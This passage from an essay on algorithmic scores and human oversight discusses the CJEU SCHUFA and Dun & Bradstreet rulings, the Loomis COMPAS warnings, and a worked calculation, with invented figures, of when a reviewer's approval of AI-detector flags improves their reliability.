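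In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* adds that the Court read the article as a general prohibition, so people don't have to invoke it.

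Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, express their view, and contest the decision.

The ruling makes the provider's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the agency can hardly call its score mere information. If the bank examines income and savings and lends to half of those applicants, the agency has a much better argument. Providers can no longer safely assume in the EU that they are only supplying a number, so they need to find out how their customers use it.

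The Court did not consider AI detectors, and a detector company's legal position may differ from SCHUFA's because SCHUFA holds its own data on consumers, while a detector company might process essays only on a university's instructions. But the Court's reasoning would be awkward for a company whose customers fail nearly every student whose essay scores above a fixed threshold.

In February 2025 the Court ruled in another credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that people affected by automated decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If a company claims trade secrecy, as happened in OQ's case, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary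 competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

### Loomis and written warnings

Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied much more on warnings in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included results from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high-risk. The trial judge mentioned this rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because the company kept its method secret and the score described groups rather than him.

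The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that a score may not be the determining factor in whether a person can safely remain in the community. Judges also have to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must contain five written warnings:

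- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weights the factors.
- The scores rely on group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies had raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
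- Its developers had designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017.

The warnings are specific and much more useful than "results may contain errors". The second states the central limit of every score discussed here. But a judge who has read it still has to decide what to do with "high risk", and the warnings give no error rate for people with similar scores. The requirement to state other reasons is also easy for a judge to meet after seeing the score. Loomis's judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but nobody can check this.

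The Wisconsin court relied on the sentencing judge's stated reasons, while the CJEU considered how the bank normally acted on scores. Even sincere reasons may not reveal how much a score influenced the person giving them. How a bank treats hundreds of applicants is better evidence, but a single defendant has no such record to point to.

### Whether human review catches errors

Most of these safeguards end with a person who reviews the score. Critics object that the reviewer may simply approve it, so that the institution can claim human judgment without getting any. A short calculation shows when this objection is right. Let a be the share of correct flags that the reviewer upholds and w the share of wrong flags that the reviewer upholds. Then

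odds that an upheld flag is correct = odds before review × a / w

If the reviewer upholds both kinds equally often, a / w is 1 and the review adds nothing to the reliability of a flag. In the invented test, 840 of the 1,000 flagged essays were AI-generated. The next table applies four invented kinds of review to them:

| Review | Correct flags upheld | Wrong flags upheld | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
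| None | 840 | 160 | 84% |
| Reviewer approves 95% of all flags | 798 | 152 | 84% |
| Reviewer sees drafts, upholds 90% of correct flags and 20% of wrong ones | 756 | 32 | 96% |
| Same reviewer, but reverses only a quarter of the flags they doubt | 819 | 128 | 86% |

The reviewer in the last row has the same evidence as the one above and privately reaches the same conclusions, but lets most doubtful flags stand, perhaps because every reversal requires a long report to a dean who dislikes reversals. With good evidence but without the authority to disagree, this reviewer prevents only 32 of the 160 errors, compared with 128 for a reviewer who acts on every doubt.

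The experiments on reliance support parts of this argument. In von Schenk's lie detection study, judges who all saw the algorithm's prediction made fewer accusations than the algorithm did, but their accusations were no more reliable. About 61% of the judges' accusations were correct, compared with 63% of the algorithm's. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong.

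Defenders of human review can reply that these people lacked the independent evidence a proper procedure would provide. A misconduct officer can ask for drafts, and a detective can check where a suspect was on the day of the crime. One university in England or Wales withdrew its finding against an autistic student when it reconsidered the case after the ombudsman intervened. This case shows that reconsideration can correct a result, but not how often it does. None of the experiments compared reviewers who had independent evidence with reviewers who had only the score, so the effect hoped for in the third row of the table is plausible but has not been measured.

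A university could test whether its reviewers catch a detector's mistakes. It could take archived essays of known origin, remove the names, and add some of them to the reviewers' ordinary cases as if the detector had flagged them. If a reviewer upholds 15 of 20 flags on human-written essays, the review isn't working. The archived essays would need their draft histories, or the test would cover only the reviewer's reading of the text. Counting how often reviewers overrule the detector is not enough, because if the detector wrongly flags only one human-written text in 5,000, careful and careless reviewers alike will uphold nearly every flag.

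It also helps to have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the score. An instructor could note any concerns about an essay first, and a second officer could compare faces without knowing which pair the software had chosen. This won't always work, since the flag is often the only reason to look closely at an essay. In that case, a colleague could assess a mix of flagged and unflagged essays without knowing which are which.

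All of this takes time, and many organizations buy classifiers to save time. Jigsaw praised the Portuguese media company Cofina in a press release for cutting its need for human moderation by 60%. That may be sensible for sports comments, but a university that saves staff time by shortening its reviews removes the step meant to protect students from false flags.
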